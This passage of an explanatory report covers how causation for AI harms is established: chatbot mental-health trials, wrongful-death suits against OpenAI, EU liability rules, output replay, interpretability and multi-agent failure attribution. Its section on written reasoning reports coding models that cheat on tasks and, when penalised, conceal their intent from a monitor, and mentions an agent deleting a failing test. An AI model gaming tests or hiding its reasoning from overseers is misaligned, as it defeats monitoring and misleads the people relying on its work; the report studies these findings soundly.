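The counts are also uncertain. OpenAI warned that such conversations are so rare that small differences in measurement can change the numbers a lot. For example, if its software wrongly flagged one user in a thousand, about 800,000 of the 1.2 million people counted as having apparent suicidal plans would be false alarms.

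### Experiments on chatbots and mental health

Randomised trials can measure how a chatbot affects people, but so far they have mostly measured moods and attitudes over a few weeks. In *Randomized Trial of a Generative AI Chatbot for Mental Health Treatment* (2025), Heinz, Mackin and colleagues gave a therapy chatbot to about half of 210 adults with symptoms of depression, anxiety or eating disorders and put the rest on a waiting list. After four weeks, depression scores had fallen by an average of 6.1 points in the chatbot group and 2.6 in the waiting-list group. The researchers had designed the chatbot for treatment and monitored its messages, so the result does not carry over to ChatGPT. Still, the trial makes it hard to assume that assistants never prevent harm. Without that assumption, 1 − 1/RR, where RR is the relative risk, is only a lower limit on the probability that an assistant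 caused a particular person's harm.

*How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) randomly assigned 981 people to use ChatGPT for four weeks through text or one of two voices, and to have different kinds of conversation. People who used ChatGPT more were lonelier and more dependent on it at the end. But the researchers did not assign the amount of use, so lonely people may have used it more. Everyone in the trial had ChatGPT, so the trial could not show whether people would have been better off without it.

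Two other teams randomly assigned the chatbot's manner, so the effects they found are causal. Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) ran trials with 3,532 people, some of whom used models adjusted to seek a relationship with the user. Over a month, people found these models less appealing but grew more attached to them, and heavy use brought no detectable benefit to psychological or social health. In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (2026), Cheng, Lee and colleagues had about 2,400 people read or discuss advice on personal conflicts. Flattering answers left people more convinced that they were right and less willing to make peace. However, becoming more stubborn in a quarrel is much less severe than becoming psychotic or suicidal.

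About 14 in 100,000 Americans die by suicide each year. By the sample-size formula for trial releases, a trial that measured suicide directly would need about 12 million people in each group for a year to detect a 10% rise. OpenAI has enough users for that, but it cannot reliably tell from its records which of them have died, and nobody could ethically assign people to a version expected to increase suicides. The company could more defensibly compare its current version with one it expected to be safer, if it could link the results to death records without exposing users' conversations.

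### The lawsuits against OpenAI

In August 2025, Matthew and Maria Raine sued OpenAI over the suicide of their 16-year-old son Adam, who had discussed suicide with ChatGPT for months. Their case, *Raine v. OpenAI*, includes claims of wrongful death, product liability and negligence, according to Claims Journal's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen’s Death by Suicide* (2025).

OpenAI denied that ChatGPT was to blame. In a court filing quoted in Hindustan Times' *From murders to suicides*, it attributed the harm to Adam's "misuse, unauthorized use, unintended use, unforeseeable use, and/or improper use" of ChatGPT. Lawler (2025) reports in *OpenAI denies liability in teen suicide lawsuit, cites ‘misuse’ of ChatGPT* that OpenAI relied on terms of use that require parental consent for teenagers and forbid using ChatGPT for self-harm. OpenAI also invoked Section 230, a US law that protects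 online services from liability for what other people publish on them. The Raines' lawyer replied that Adam had used ChatGPT "in the very way it was programmed to act."

According to NBC News, OpenAI also said that Adam had suicidal thoughts for several years before he used ChatGPT, and that the chatbot directed him to seek help more than 100 times. The earlier thoughts make it more likely that he would have died anyway, but they do not settle the but-for question. A long-standing illness and a harmful conversation can both be necessary for a death, just as the bank's new update and its old rule were both necessary for a refusal.

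The answer also depends on what the system is compared with, as it did with the Flash Crash. OpenAI's critics and defenders might compare Adam's death with what would have happened if ChatGPT had never existed. A product defect claim usually requires a narrower comparison with a version that lacked the defect, such as one that stopped the conversation or alerted his parents. ChatGPT could prevent more suicides than it causes and still have a defect that killed someone, so the most useful population figure would be the difference in harm between two versions of ChatGPT, not between users and non-users.

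Some cases offer more evidence about the individual than Adam's does. In October 2026, the parents of Bowen Wan, a 31-year-old engineer with epilepsy, sued OpenAI over her death, which a medical examiner attributed to sudden unexpected death in epilepsy. They allege that ChatGPT gave her a 25-day plan for stopping her seizure medication and urged her to keep it from her doctors. IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Faces Wrongful Death Lawsuit After ChatGPT Coached Epilepsy Patient off Medication* reports that, according to the complaint, her medication had fallen to a fifth of the lowest therapeutic level when she died. Her neurologist said he would not have considered taking her off it.

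This claim depends on showing that ChatGPT's advice led Wan to stop her medication and that stopping it caused her death. Her conversations could show whether she had already decided to stop. For the second link, the blood level is physical evidence of a kind that no suicide case has. None of the allegations has yet been proven, and some doubt would remain even if a court accepted them all, because people with epilepsy who take their medication can also die suddenly.

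The parents of Mathias Habib, a 15-year-old from Lebanon, rely more on ruling out other explanations for his death. LBCI's *Lebanese family sues OpenAI over death of 15-year-old Mathias Habib* (2026) reports that, according to them, a police investigation found no history of mental illness or family conflict and named his long philosophical conversations with AI as a contributing factor. Ruling out known causes makes the remaining one more likely, but some suicides have no cause that investigators can find. The account of the investigation also comes from the family, and a "contributing factor" may not have been necessary for the death to occur.

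San Francisco Superior Court's *Order Re* (2026) brought together 12 suits in February, including one by the Raines, who had opposed this. By December there were 33 suits, and The San Francisco Focal's *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026) describes a central dispute over whether ChatGPT is a product or a service. If it is a service, the families could not use the strict rules for defective products. They would still have their negligence and wrongful death claims, which *AI Companies Could Be Liable for Violence Inspired by Their Chatbots* (2026), a law journal article, predicts will depend on causation. As of early December 2026, no court has publicly ruled on whether ChatGPT caused any of these deaths.

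OpenAI asked a federal court in October to dismiss three suits over a 2025 mass shooting at Florida State University, arguing that chatbots are not liable for a third party's criminal use of factual information (Field (2026), in *OpenAI Asserts ChatGPT Not Liable For 'Third Party' Crime*). A but-for link alone would not defeat this argument, because US law also requires the cause to be *proximate*, meaning closely enough connected to the harm to justify liability. This often depends on whether the harm was foreseeable, which population figures can help show. A company that counts a million users a week with signs of suicidal plans can hardly call such use unforeseeable from then on, even though the count can't establish who caused any one death. OpenAI published its figures six months after Adam Raine died, so the Raines would need to show what the company knew before his death.

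### How courts decide when the cause is uncertain

In most US civil cases, a plaintiff has to show that her claim is more likely true than not. Some courts have taken this to require a relative risk above 2, because the simple formula then gives a probability of causation above 50%. In 1995, for example, a federal appeals court required families who blamed the morning sickness drug Bendectin for birth defects to show that it more than doubled the risk.

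This rule can produce odd results. With a relative risk of 1.1, all 11,000 people in the first example would lose their cases, although the assistant made 1,000 of them ill. With a relative risk of 2.1, there would be 21,000 cases and every claimant would win, including the 10,000 who would have fallen ill anyway. A company that slightly raised the risk for a billion people would pay nothing, even though it could harm far more people than a company that greatly raised the risk for a few.

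Courts could instead award each of the 11,000 people 9% of her losses. The company would then pay the right total, but it would underpay the 1,000 people it had harmed and compensate 10,000 it had not. In 2006, Britain's highest court ruled that when a worker developed mesothelioma, an asbestos cancer, after exposure at several firms, each employer had to pay only in proportion to the risk it had created. Parliament reversed the decision within months, so a victim could again claim full damages from any one of the employers.

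The doubling rule is weakest when there is good evidence about the individual. A relative risk of 1.1 is an average over all users, including people who only ask for recipes. Someone whose conversations show that an assistant talked her out of calling a doctor belongs to a much smaller group, in which the risk may be far higher. Chat records therefore give these plaintiffs individual evidence that the women in the Lipitor suit lacked, though nobody has data on what usually happens to people who have such conversations.

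Governments can also sue without tracing any one person's harm. On 14 October 2026, eight US state attorneys general each sued OpenAI, alleging that it marketed ChatGPT as safe while its design exposed children and other vulnerable people to serious risks (Taylor, Friedman and Matelis, 2026, *How State AG Suits Target AI Design With Consumer Laws*). Such claims can rest on what a company told the public, so a state generally does not have to prove that the product caused a particular death. They may also reach the small harms that Lu (2025) describes in *Regulating Algorithmic Harms*, which add up across millions of people but which the victims do not notice and so do not sue over.

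### The European Union's presumptions

The European Union's revised Product Liability Directive, Directive 2024/2853, changes who has to prove what in claims over products placed on the market after 9 December 2026. It treats software as a product, including AI systems used over the internet, so European claimants should not have to argue that question, which is now before the court in San Francisco. The directive allows compensation for death, injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damaged property and lost personal data. It does not cover purely financial losses, so a person wrongly refused a loan gets no compensation under it.

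A claimant still has to prove a defect, damage and a causal link between them, but the directive helps in three ways:

- If she presents enough facts to make her claim plausible, a court can order the company to disclose relevant evidence, within limits of necessity and proportion and with protection for trade secrets. If the company refuses, the court presumes that the product was defective.
- If she establishes a defect and her harm is of a kind typically consistent with it, the court presumes the causal link.
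- If technical or scientific complexity makes proof excessively difficult despite disclosure, and she shows that a defect or a causal link is likely, the court presumes whichever she could not prove.

The company can try to rebut each of these presumptions. Examples of complexity in the directive's introductory text include a link between a drug and an illness, and a link that a claimant could prove only by explaining the inner workings of an AI system.

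These rules would not help someone whose only evidence was a 9% probability of causation, because 9% is not "likely" on any ordinary reading. The second presumption could matter more. If a court found that an assistant was defective because it encouraged suicidal users, a user's suicide would be typical of that defect. The company would then have to prove that the user would have died anyway, which may be as hard as it is for the family to prove the opposite. When the evidence is inconclusive, the side with the burden of proof loses, so shifting the burden can decide the outcome.

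This may sometimes make a company pay for a death it did not cause. But the company can usually reduce the uncertainty more easily, since it has the old versions of the model and the test results, and can run further experiments. A rule that makes it pay when evidence is missing also gives it a reason to collect that evidence. Disclosure should matter less in US cases, where plaintiffs can already demand large amounts of evidence before trial.

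In 2022 the European Commission proposed a second law, the AI Liability Directive, to cover claims that someone was at fault, including claims against businesses that use AI but do not make it. Once a claimant had shown a relevant fault, a court could have presumed that the fault influenced the AI system's output. The claimant would still have had to prove that the output caused her harm, which is harder in most chatbot cases. The Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement, and withdrew it later that year. National law still governs these fault claims.

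### How people choose among the AI, the user and the developer

Jurors and judges bring their own sense of what counts as a cause. *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (Carro and Lagnado, 2026) reports five online studies of how British and American participants judge causes. Each participant read a story in which an AI system hacked bank accounts or helped hack them, then rated from 0 to 100 how much each party had caused the losses. The second study varied how much autonomy the AI had.

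| What happened in the story | User's average rating | AI's average rating |
|---|---|---|
| The user told the AI to make money by hacking | 82 | 62 |
| The user asked for money and the AI chose to hack | 51 | 80 |
| The AI chose both the goal and the hacking | 48 | 78 |

Participants gave the higher rating to whoever had chosen the crime. They were not simply choosing whoever acted last, because the AI did the hacking in all three stories. When the AI had chosen to hack, the ratings changed little if it had also chosen the goal.

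Participants also estimated how likely the losses would have been without each party, which is close to the but-for test. In the first story, these estimates did not differ significantly between the user and the AI, yet the user's causal rating was 20 points higher than the AI's. A juror asked about "cause" may therefore be thinking partly about who meant to do wrong.

People judged humans more harshly than machines for the same act. When the researchers swapped the roles, so that an AI asked for money and a person chose to hack, the person's rating rose above 90 and the AI's fell below 30.

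In the fourth study, the stories included the AI's developer. In one story, the user asked only for money, and the developer had skipped security tests. Participants rated the developer about as causal as the AI that did the hacking. In the other, the user ordered the hacking, and the developer had found the danger in testing but released the system anyway. Participants rated the developer about as causal as the user and thought the developer was best able to foresee the harm. The developer's causal ratings were similar in both stories, but this does not show that people consider skipping tests as bad as ignoring the results, because the user also behaved differently.

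Compared with the second study, adding the developer lowered the ratings of the user but hardly changed those of the AI. In the fifth study, the researchers described the AI as two parts, a language model that planned and a tool that acted. The user who had asked only for money was rated 25 instead of 51, although he had done the same thing.

These last comparisons are weaker than they look, because Carro and Lagnado recruited the participants for each study separately. The average age was about 45 in the fifth study and about 38 in the second, and the two groups may have differed in other ways that affected their answers.

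The findings suggest that lawyers can influence a verdict by choosing whose decisions to describe. OpenAI's filing in the Raine case focuses on what the user did, while the families focus on the company's decisions in designing ChatGPT. But the findings may not apply to such cases, because a distressed teenager has little in common with a user who orders a bank robbery. The stories also told participants exactly what each party had contributed, which a jury in a chatbot case would have to work out.

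## Can a system's reasoning and records show why it acted?

Jurors, engineers and others investigating a real failure have to work from what the system left behind, such as a decision, a log of messages or several pages of a model's reasoning. How much they can prove from this material depends on what makes the system hard to understand.

### Secrecy, complexity and missing records

A bank that refuses an applicant may know why but decline to say. It may have the software and every record of the case but be unable to follow a calculation that involves billions of numbers. Or it may be unable to find out why because it never stored the application in the form its software received.

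A court can order disclosure, or a company can publish its code, as OpenAI does for the part of Codex that Fitch investigated. This solves the problem of secrecy, but publishing a model's billions of numbers does not make them understandable. Understanding a complex model takes experiments and special tools. Alternatively, the bank could use a simpler model, such as a scorecard that adds fixed points for income, savings and past repayments. An applicant could check the total by hand, though the scorecard might predict defaults less well.

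Missing records are the hardest problem to fix afterwards, because neither a court order nor a better tool can recover an input that nobody stored. The bank has to decide what to keep before anything goes wrong, which is one reason some laws require companies to keep logs.

In *Seeing the Whole Elephant*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) examined other researchers' records of 184 failures by teams of AI agents. They judged that in at least 21% of these failures, a developer could not reliably find the cause from the agents' outputs alone. The logs often included some of the agents' reasoning but left out the exact instructions and messages each agent had received, so a reader could not tell what information the agent had.

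### Running the same case again

The simplest experiment is to replay a case with one input changed. Suppose the bank's software refuses an applicant who earns $38,000 a year. The bank reruns her application with an income of $41,000 and the software accepts it. Her lower income was therefore a but-for cause of the refusal. The bank can learn this without understanding the model, because it only has to compare two outputs.

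Changing an applicant's income to see whether the model still refuses her doesn't show how the model used her income, or whether it was right to do so. Like any but-for test, this may also miss a cause when another is enough for a refusal on its own. Some altered applications also describe people who could not exist, such as a 25-year-old with 20 years in the same job, and the model's response to them is a poor guide to how it treats real people.

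Language models add another difficulty, because the same prompt can produce different answers. The main reason is *sampling*, in which the software picks each token partly at random. If "refuse" has a probability of 60% and "approve" has 40%, identical applications can get different decisions. An engineer can avoid this by always taking the most likely token, or can repeat the random choices by saving and reusing the *seed*, the number that starts the random-number generator.

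Answers can still differ because computers round their results, which makes the order of a calculation matter. In most programming languages, adding 0.1 and 0.2 and then 0.3 gives 0.6000000000000001, whereas adding 0.1 to the sum of 0.2 and 0.3 gives 0.6. A language model does billions of such calculations for each token. When two tokens are almost equally likely, rounding can decide which one scores higher. The model then continues from that token, so a tiny difference can lead to a very different answer.

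The order of a model's calculations can change because of *batching*, in which a server processes several people's requests together. The size of the batch affects how the chip divides up its sums, so a person's answer can depend on how busy the service was. For *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025), the AI company Thinking Machines Lab sent one prompt to a model 1,000 times, always taking the most likely token, and got 80 different answers. After its engineers rewrote the calculations so that batch size no longer affected their order, all 1,000 answers were identical. The change that allowed exact replay also made the model slower.

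To replay an answer exactly, an investigator needs:

- the same version of the model, the same software and the same type of chip
- the settings and the seed
- the complete input, including the system prompt, the earlier conversation and any documents the software added
- calculations that do not depend on other people's requests, or a copy of the original batch.

The investigator also needs the replies that an agent received from any websites it visited or programs it ran. Saved replies are enough to repeat the run as it happened, but they may not be sufficient for testing a correction, because the corrected agent might open a web page that the original run never opened.

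When exact replay is impossible, the investigator can run the case many times. Suppose a model refuses an application in 80 of 100 runs, but in only 20 of 100 after the bank corrects a misread address. The misreading makes refusal more likely. The same method that gives a range for a patient's illness puts the probability that the misreading caused this particular refusal between 75% and 100%, ignoring sampling error.

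### Looking inside a single model

*Feature attribution* divides a model's output among its inputs. One common version, the Shapley value, adds the inputs one at a time in every possible order and averages the change each one makes. Suppose the bank's model estimates the risk that an applicant will not repay, and the bank refuses anyone above 30%.

| Late payment on record | New job | Estimated risk |
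|---|---|---|
| No | No | 10% |
| Yes | No | 20% |
| No | Yes | 15% |
| Yes | Yes | 45% |

An applicant with both a late payment and a new job has a risk of 45%. Adding the late payment first raises the risk by 10 points, and adding it after the new job raises it by 30, so its Shapley value is the average, 20. The new job's value is the average of 5 and 25, or 15. The two values and the starting risk of 10% add up to 45%.

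The bank might tell her that the late payment contributed 20 points to her risk, which is its Shapley value. But without the late payment, her risk would have fallen by 30 points, to 15%, and she would have got the loan. She would also have got it without the new job, with a risk of 20%. Both were but-for causes of the refusal, which the Shapley values do not show. Shapley values are more useful for checking whether a model relies heavily on something it should ignore, such as an applicant's neighbourhood. They also depend on the analyst's starting point. For example, measuring income from zero gives different values than measuring it from the average applicant's income.

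Researchers can also trace the computations inside a model by finding patterns of internal activity that correspond to ideas, then suppressing or replacing one to see whether the answer changes. This is a but-for test on part of the model. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Anthropic's researchers asked Claude 3.5 Haiku for the capital of the state containing Dallas. When they replaced the pattern that represented Texas with the one for California, the model answered Sacramento instead of Austin. The model had therefore used an internal step about Texas to reach its answer, whether or not it wrote that step down.

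Evidence from a model's internal computation is strong but takes a lot of work to get. Anthropic reported that its method gave satisfying insight into about a quarter of the prompts its researchers tried, and that even a short prompt could take hours to analyse. The method also requires access to the model's internal numbers, which are kept secret from outsiders who can use the model only through a website.

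### The model's written reasoning

Many models now write out their reasoning before they answer, and anyone can read it in minutes, but it may not show how they reached the answer. In the same Anthropic study, Claude added 36 and 59 by estimating the total along one internal path and working out the last digit along another. When asked how it had done the sum, it described carrying the one, as schools teach, which is a plausible way to add but not the way it had done the calculation.

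Claude wrote that explanation after it had answered. Reasoning written before an answer is better evidence, because the model uses that text when producing the answer, so the text can affect the result. But the reasoning may leave out other things that affected the result.

In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Anthropic researchers tested whether a model's reasoning shows why it gave an answer. They asked models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint that pointed to a particular answer. When a model switched to that answer, the hint had probably caused the switch. In those cases, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's reasoning mentioned the hint 25% of the time, and DeepSeek R1's did so 39% of the time.

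These figures may understate how informative written reasoning is in harder tasks, because a model can follow a simple hint without working anything out. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, tested hints too complicated to use without written working. In *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite "Unfaithfulness"* (2025), it reports that the reasoning almost always revealed the hint's influence.

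OpenAI's *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior* (2025) found that written reasoning can be very useful for catching cheating. A second model, monitoring one that was learning to code, detected 95% of certain kinds of cheating when it could read the coding model's reasoning and about 60% when it could see only the actions. But when OpenAI penalised the coding model for reasoning that revealed an intention to cheat, the model often kept cheating without revealing the intention. An investigator therefore needs to know how a company trained its model before deciding how far to trust the reasoning.

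*Reasoning Models Struggle to Control Their Chains of Thought* (2026) found that models seldom followed instructions about how to write their reasoning, such as avoiding a particular word, although they often followed the same instructions in their final answers. This suggests that they would also find it hard to conceal a motive deliberately, but it does not rule out accidental omissions like those in Anthropic's test.

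Written reasoning is better at revealing a cause than at ruling one out. If a coding agent writes that it will delete a test because the test keeps failing, the investigator has a strong lead and can check it by replay. But an applicant's address may still have affected a lending model's decision even if the model's reasoning never mentions it.

### Finding the decisive error in a team of agents

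In a team of agents, one agent can reason soundly and still give a wrong answer because another agent gave it bad information. Suppose the bank replaces its lending software with three agents. The Reader takes the applicant's income from her payslip. The Calculator works out what share of that income the loan repayments would take. The Decider accepts her if the share is 30% or less. Her payslip shows $2,000 every two weeks, or about $4,333 a month, and the repayments would be $900 a month.

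| Step | What the agent did | What it should have done |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Reader | Recorded $2,000 a month | Recorded $4,333 a month |
| 2. Calculator | Found a share of 45% | Found a share of 21% |
| 3. Decider | Refused the loan | Accepted the loan |

If an investigator corrects the Reader's entry and reruns the rest, the Calculator finds a share of 21% and the Decider accepts. Replacing the Calculator's 45% with 21% or reversing the Decider's refusal would also get the applicant the loan, so all three steps pass the but-for test. *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (Zhang, Yin and colleagues, 2025) chooses among such steps by defining the *decisive error* as the earliest one whose correction would turn failure into success. Here that is the Reader's error, which is a sensible choice because the other two agents did their jobs correctly with the figures they received.

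The investigator might easily pick the wrong step, because a share of 45% looks alarming while an income of $2,000 a month looks ordinary. *Can Failed Trajectories Reveal Where Agents Go Wrong?* (2026) describes the general problem that later steps can show stronger signs of failure than the earlier mistake they build on. Agents also tend to carry on after a mistake, whereas an ordinary program often stops with an error message at the point where it fails.

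The definition is harder to apply when there are two mistakes. Suppose the Calculator also misreads the repayments as $1,500. Correcting only the Reader gives a share of 35%, and correcting only the Calculator gives 45%, so the Decider refuses either way. The only single change that would get her the loan is to make the Decider break its own rule. The but-for test had the same problem with the bank's two faulty updates.

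Researchers handle this in different ways. Zhang and colleagues assume that once someone corrects a step, the later steps will also be right, so they would still blame the Reader. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (*AgenTracer*, 2025) instead rerun the later steps, which might repeat the second mistake. Chen and colleagues look for the point when failure became inevitable. If the Calculator was supposed to check the income against the payslip, they would blame the Calculator, because it could still have caught the Reader's mistake. A tool's answer could therefore be right by one definition and wrong by another.

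### The first large test

In May 2025, Zhang and colleagues published Who&When, a set of 184 failures from 127 systems of agents. The systems had tried to answer questions that required web searches, files and calculations. Three experts spent 84 hours in total, or about 27 minutes per failure, identifying the responsible agent and the decisive step. They were unsure about 15% to 30% of their first judgments and settled those by discussion.

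The researchers then asked language models, mainly GPT-4o, to do the same job. In one method, the model read the whole log at once. In another, it read one step at a time and stopped at the first mistake it found. In a third, binary search, it repeatedly judged which half of the remaining log contained the mistake.

Reading the whole log worked best for finding the agent, naming the right one in 53.5% of cases, but it found the right step in only about 9%, less often than random guessing. Reading one step at a time worked best for finding the step, succeeding in 14.2% of cases, but it named the right agent in only about 32%. Finding the agent is easier partly because a log has few agents but many steps. For the longest logs, of 93 to 130 steps, every method's success at finding the step fell to almost zero.

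### What better records add

Chen and colleagues built a set of 220 failures with fuller *traces*, which are ordered records of the agents' inputs, messages, tool calls and outputs. They also kept working copies of the systems so that a tool could rerun them. Their test gave the same kind of tool different amounts of information about the same failures, so it provides the clearest evidence of how useful the records are.

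Given only the agents' outputs, the tool found the right step in 17% of cases and the right agent in 54%. Given the inputs and the details of how each system was set up as well, it found the step in 30% and the agent in 66%. The inputs mattered more than the setup details. A tool that could also rerun the system from a suspected step found the step in 33% and the agent in 67%. The gain from rerunning was only about six more correct steps in 220 failures, so it could be due to chance.

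Early mistakes remained hard to find even with full records. In one system, Magentic-One, most decisive errors came early, but the tools found only 8% of those in the first third of the run, compared with 52% of those in the last third. An early planning mistake may have no visible effect until a later search fails.

All these figures come from tests in which the tool was given the correct answer to the original question. A company would have that answer when testing its agents on solved problems, but often not when a customer's task went wrong. Without the answer, the figures for finding the step fell from 30% to 26%, and from 33% to 28% with replay.

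### Where results stand in late 2026

The 2025 methods work considerably better with newer models. Deng, Zheng and colleagues reran them in *DeFA* (2026) on the original 184 failures, using three recent models. Binary search found the right step in 31.5% to 37.5% of cases, about double its rate with GPT-4o. The comparison is rough because the two teams averaged their results differently. The dataset had also been public for more than a year, so the newer models might have seen some of the answers in training.

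Deng and colleagues' own method did even better. It maps which steps used information from earlier ones, then follows each suspicious step back to its sources and forward to its effects. With the best of the three models, it identified the right agent in 72.3% of cases and the right step in 52.7%. In one case, an agent fetched a table of film rankings, and another left *Demon Slayer* out of the domestic top ten although the table listed it tenth, so the final answer was five films instead of six. The method correctly traced the error to the agent that misread the table.

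Other researchers train small programs on failures whose causes they already know. Experts take too long to label thousands of failures by hand, so *AgenTracer* describes two ways to automate the work. In one, a model corrects the steps of a failed run one at a time, starting with the first, and reruns the rest each time until the task succeeds. In the other, the researchers plant a mistake in a successful run. If the run then fails, they know which step caused the failure. The two methods produced more than 2,000 labelled failures.

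Labels from reruns can be wrong because agents' outputs vary from run to run. The published procedure tries each correction once and stops at the first success. If each rerun has a 20% chance of succeeding by luck and the real mistake is at step 11, there is an 89% chance that an earlier step will be wrongly labeled as decisive. Repeating each rerun many times would reduce the problem but require many times as much computation.

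In *ASCon*, Jiang, Ran and colleagues (2026) tested several programs on an extended version of these automatically labelled failures, and then on Who&When without retraining them. StepFinder is another small program trained on labelled failures, and DeepSeek-V4-Pro is a general language model.

| Program | Right step, automatically labelled failures | Right step, Who&When |
|---|---|---|
| ASCon | 63.3% | 20.1% |
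| StepFinder | 52.7% | 19.0% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 32.7% | 22.3% |
| AgenTracer | 22.4% | 26.6% |

ASCon did best on the automatically labelled failures, far ahead of AgenTracer, but AgenTracer did better on Who&When. ASCon and StepFinder had apparently learned patterns that were much less common in failures from other sources. Still, DeepSeek-V4-Pro's success rate on Who&When nearly doubled, to 43.5%, when Jiang and colleagues gave it what ASCon had flagged as suspect.

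Different papers can report different scores for the same model on the same data. Deng and colleagues also had DeepSeek-V4-Pro read each Who&When log all at once, and it found the right step in 14.7% of cases, compared with 22.3% for Jiang and colleagues. Details such as prompt wording may explain the difference, so a gap of a few points between two papers means little.

In *RecordRoute*, Duan, Li and colleagues (2026) compared planted mistakes with failures that arose naturally. Their program ranks the steps in a log by the words and word fragments in each step. They trained it and two rivals separately on each kind of failure, using Chen and colleagues' collection for the natural ones.

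| Program | Right step, planted mistakes | Right step, natural failures |
|---|---|---|
| RecordRoute | 88.5% | 27.1% |
| ASCon | 77.1% | 18.8% |
| StepFinder | 73.3% | 11.0% |
| Random guess | 31.1% | 8.7% |

Part of the drop comes from differences in log length and training data, rather than from the difference between planted and natural mistakes. The logs with planted mistakes had about six entries each, compared with 27 steps for the natural failures, so a random guess was far more likely to find a planted mistake. The programs also had 6,257 planted examples to learn from but only 218 natural ones.

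Even so, the planted mistakes probably looked unusual. RecordRoute still found 87% of them after the researchers hid the task and masked the meaningful words in the logs, so it must have relied heavily on the form of the text. It also did much worse with agent systems it had not seen in training, finding the right step in 49% of all their failures, no better than always blaming the last step.

A developer should therefore give little weight to the scores above 80%. For natural failures, the best published methods find the exact step about half the time on Who&When and about a third of the time on Chen and colleagues' longer traces. A tool's first choice is a reasonable place to start, but someone still has to check it.

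### When a failure has several defensible causes

In *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems*, Kim and colleagues (2026) object to scoring failure-attribution tools against a single correct step. They asked three experts to read 289 failed runs and mark every step that had helped to cause the failure. Of the steps that at least one expert marked, all three marked only 16.2%, two marked 27.8%, and one marked 56.1%.

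The experts often disagreed because they had different ideas of what the agents should have done. One expert might blame the agent that began by writing code, because the team should have searched the web first, while another might consider the code a reasonable start and blame a later step. Neither is obviously mistaken, but a benchmark that accepts only one answer will mark the other wrong.

In and colleagues therefore have a model judge each run several times. They rank the steps by how often the model marks them as at fault, then compare this ranking with the experts'. On this measure, where 1 is a perfect match, Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 0.44 on the longer runs and random guessing scored 0.13. Combinations of different companies' models scored up to 0.50. The researchers conclude that the tests, not the models, caused the poor results in earlier work.

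The objection is partly right. In the bank example, all three agents' steps pass the but-for test, and the rule that picks the earliest is a convention. But the figures from In and colleagues probably overstate the disagreement, because the experts could mark as many steps as they liked and had no rule for choosing among them. Chen and colleagues' experts, who had a stricter definition, scored 0.64 for agreement before any discussion, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is complete agreement.

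Disputed labels can't explain all of the tools' errors either. When Chen and colleagues added the missing inputs but kept the same labels, the tool's success rate at finding the step rose from 17% to 30%. If the labels had been mostly a matter of opinion, better records would not have helped so much.

A developer may not need to trace a mistake to a single agent. The bank could fix how the Reader handles payslips, or have the Calculator check each income, and either would prevent the same mistake next time. To decide what to repair first, it mainly needs to know which agent fails most often. Zhang and colleagues found that all three of their 2025 methods correctly identified the agent responsible for the most failures in Magentic-One, even though the methods were often wrong about individual runs. That would help the bank reduce refusals in future, but a refused applicant still would not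 know which agent had made the mistake in her case.

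## Can people supervise decisions they have no time to review?

The experts who labelled the Who&When failures spent about 27 minutes on each, working from the finished log. Someone supervising a live system usually has far less time and does not yet know whether anything has gone wrong.

### Approving, watching and setting rules

A reviewer can approve each decision before it takes effect, an arrangement often called a *human in the loop*. The system then runs no faster than its reviewers. A reviewer who needs 30 seconds per decision can handle 960 in an eight-hour shift. That may be enough for loans and insurance claims, which can wait hours or days, but not for software that sends an order every millisecond.

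She can instead watch the system and step in when something looks wrong, as a *human on the loop*. This can work even when the system decides faster than she can read, as long as the harm builds up slowly enough for her to notice and stop it. The bank in the earlier example had hours to do this. Knight's staff were watching too, but they had left 97 warnings unread, and the firm was losing about $10 million a minute.

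A supervisor can also set rules in advance, such as the largest loan the software may grant or the loss at which it must shut down. Rules work at any speed because she finishes her part before the system starts. But they cover only the problems she foresaw, so someone still has to watch for others. A bank might combine three methods, letting software grant small loans under a rule, sending large ones to a reviewer, and having a manager watch the totals.

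### How many reviewers it takes

If a company's software makes a million decisions a day and a reviewer needs 30 seconds for each, reviewing them all would take about 8,300 hours, or 1,040 eight-hour shifts, every day. Most companies would review a sample instead.

Now suppose a new fault spoils one decision in 10,000, or 100 a day, and reviewers recognise half of the faulty decisions they see. The average number of faulty decisions before someone recognises one is:

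**1 ÷ (share of decisions reviewed × share of faults recognised)**

| Share reviewed | Shifts per day | Faulty decisions recognised per day | Average wait for the first | Faulty decisions by then |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1,040 | 50 | about 30 minutes | 2 |
| 10% | 104 | 5 | about 5 hours | 20 |
| 1% | 10 | 0.5 | 2 days | 200 |
| 0.1% | 1 | 0.05 | 20 days | 2,000 |

Even the company that reviews every decision misses half the faulty ones. The company that reviews a 1% sample makes 200 faulty decisions on average before a reviewer recognises one, and there is a 5% chance that it will make about 600 or more. A rarer fault would take longer to find but would harm about the same number of people first. If it affected one decision in 100,000, finding it would take 20 days on average, and the company would still make about 200 faulty decisions in that time.

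Reviewers can recognise a faulty decision and still miss the fault that caused it. If they wrongly object to 1% of sound decisions, a daily sample of 10,000 produces about 100 false objections a day and one correct objection every two days. Someone has to sort through these, and may dismiss the correct one as an isolated mistake.

The company can do better by choosing which decisions to review. If it could pick out a riskier 1% of decisions that contained half of the faulty ones, its ten reviewers would recognise 25 faulty decisions a day, the first after about an hour. This fails when the faulty decisions look ordinary, as in the earlier example, where the applicant's income of $2,000 a month looked ordinary. A company therefore also needs to review some decisions at random.

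### Cigna's 1.2 seconds per claim

The US health insurer Cigna had doctors sign refusals too quickly to have read the patients' files, according to a March 2023 investigation by ProPublica and The Capitol Forum. Internal documents showed that Cigna's doctors refused more than 300,000 payment requests over two months of 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. Software called PxDx, short for "procedure to diagnosis", checked whether the patient's diagnosis was on Cigna's list of accepted diagnoses for that test or treatment. If it was not, a Cigna doctor signed the refusal. Former employees said the doctors signed in batches without opening files, and one said it took ten seconds to do 50.

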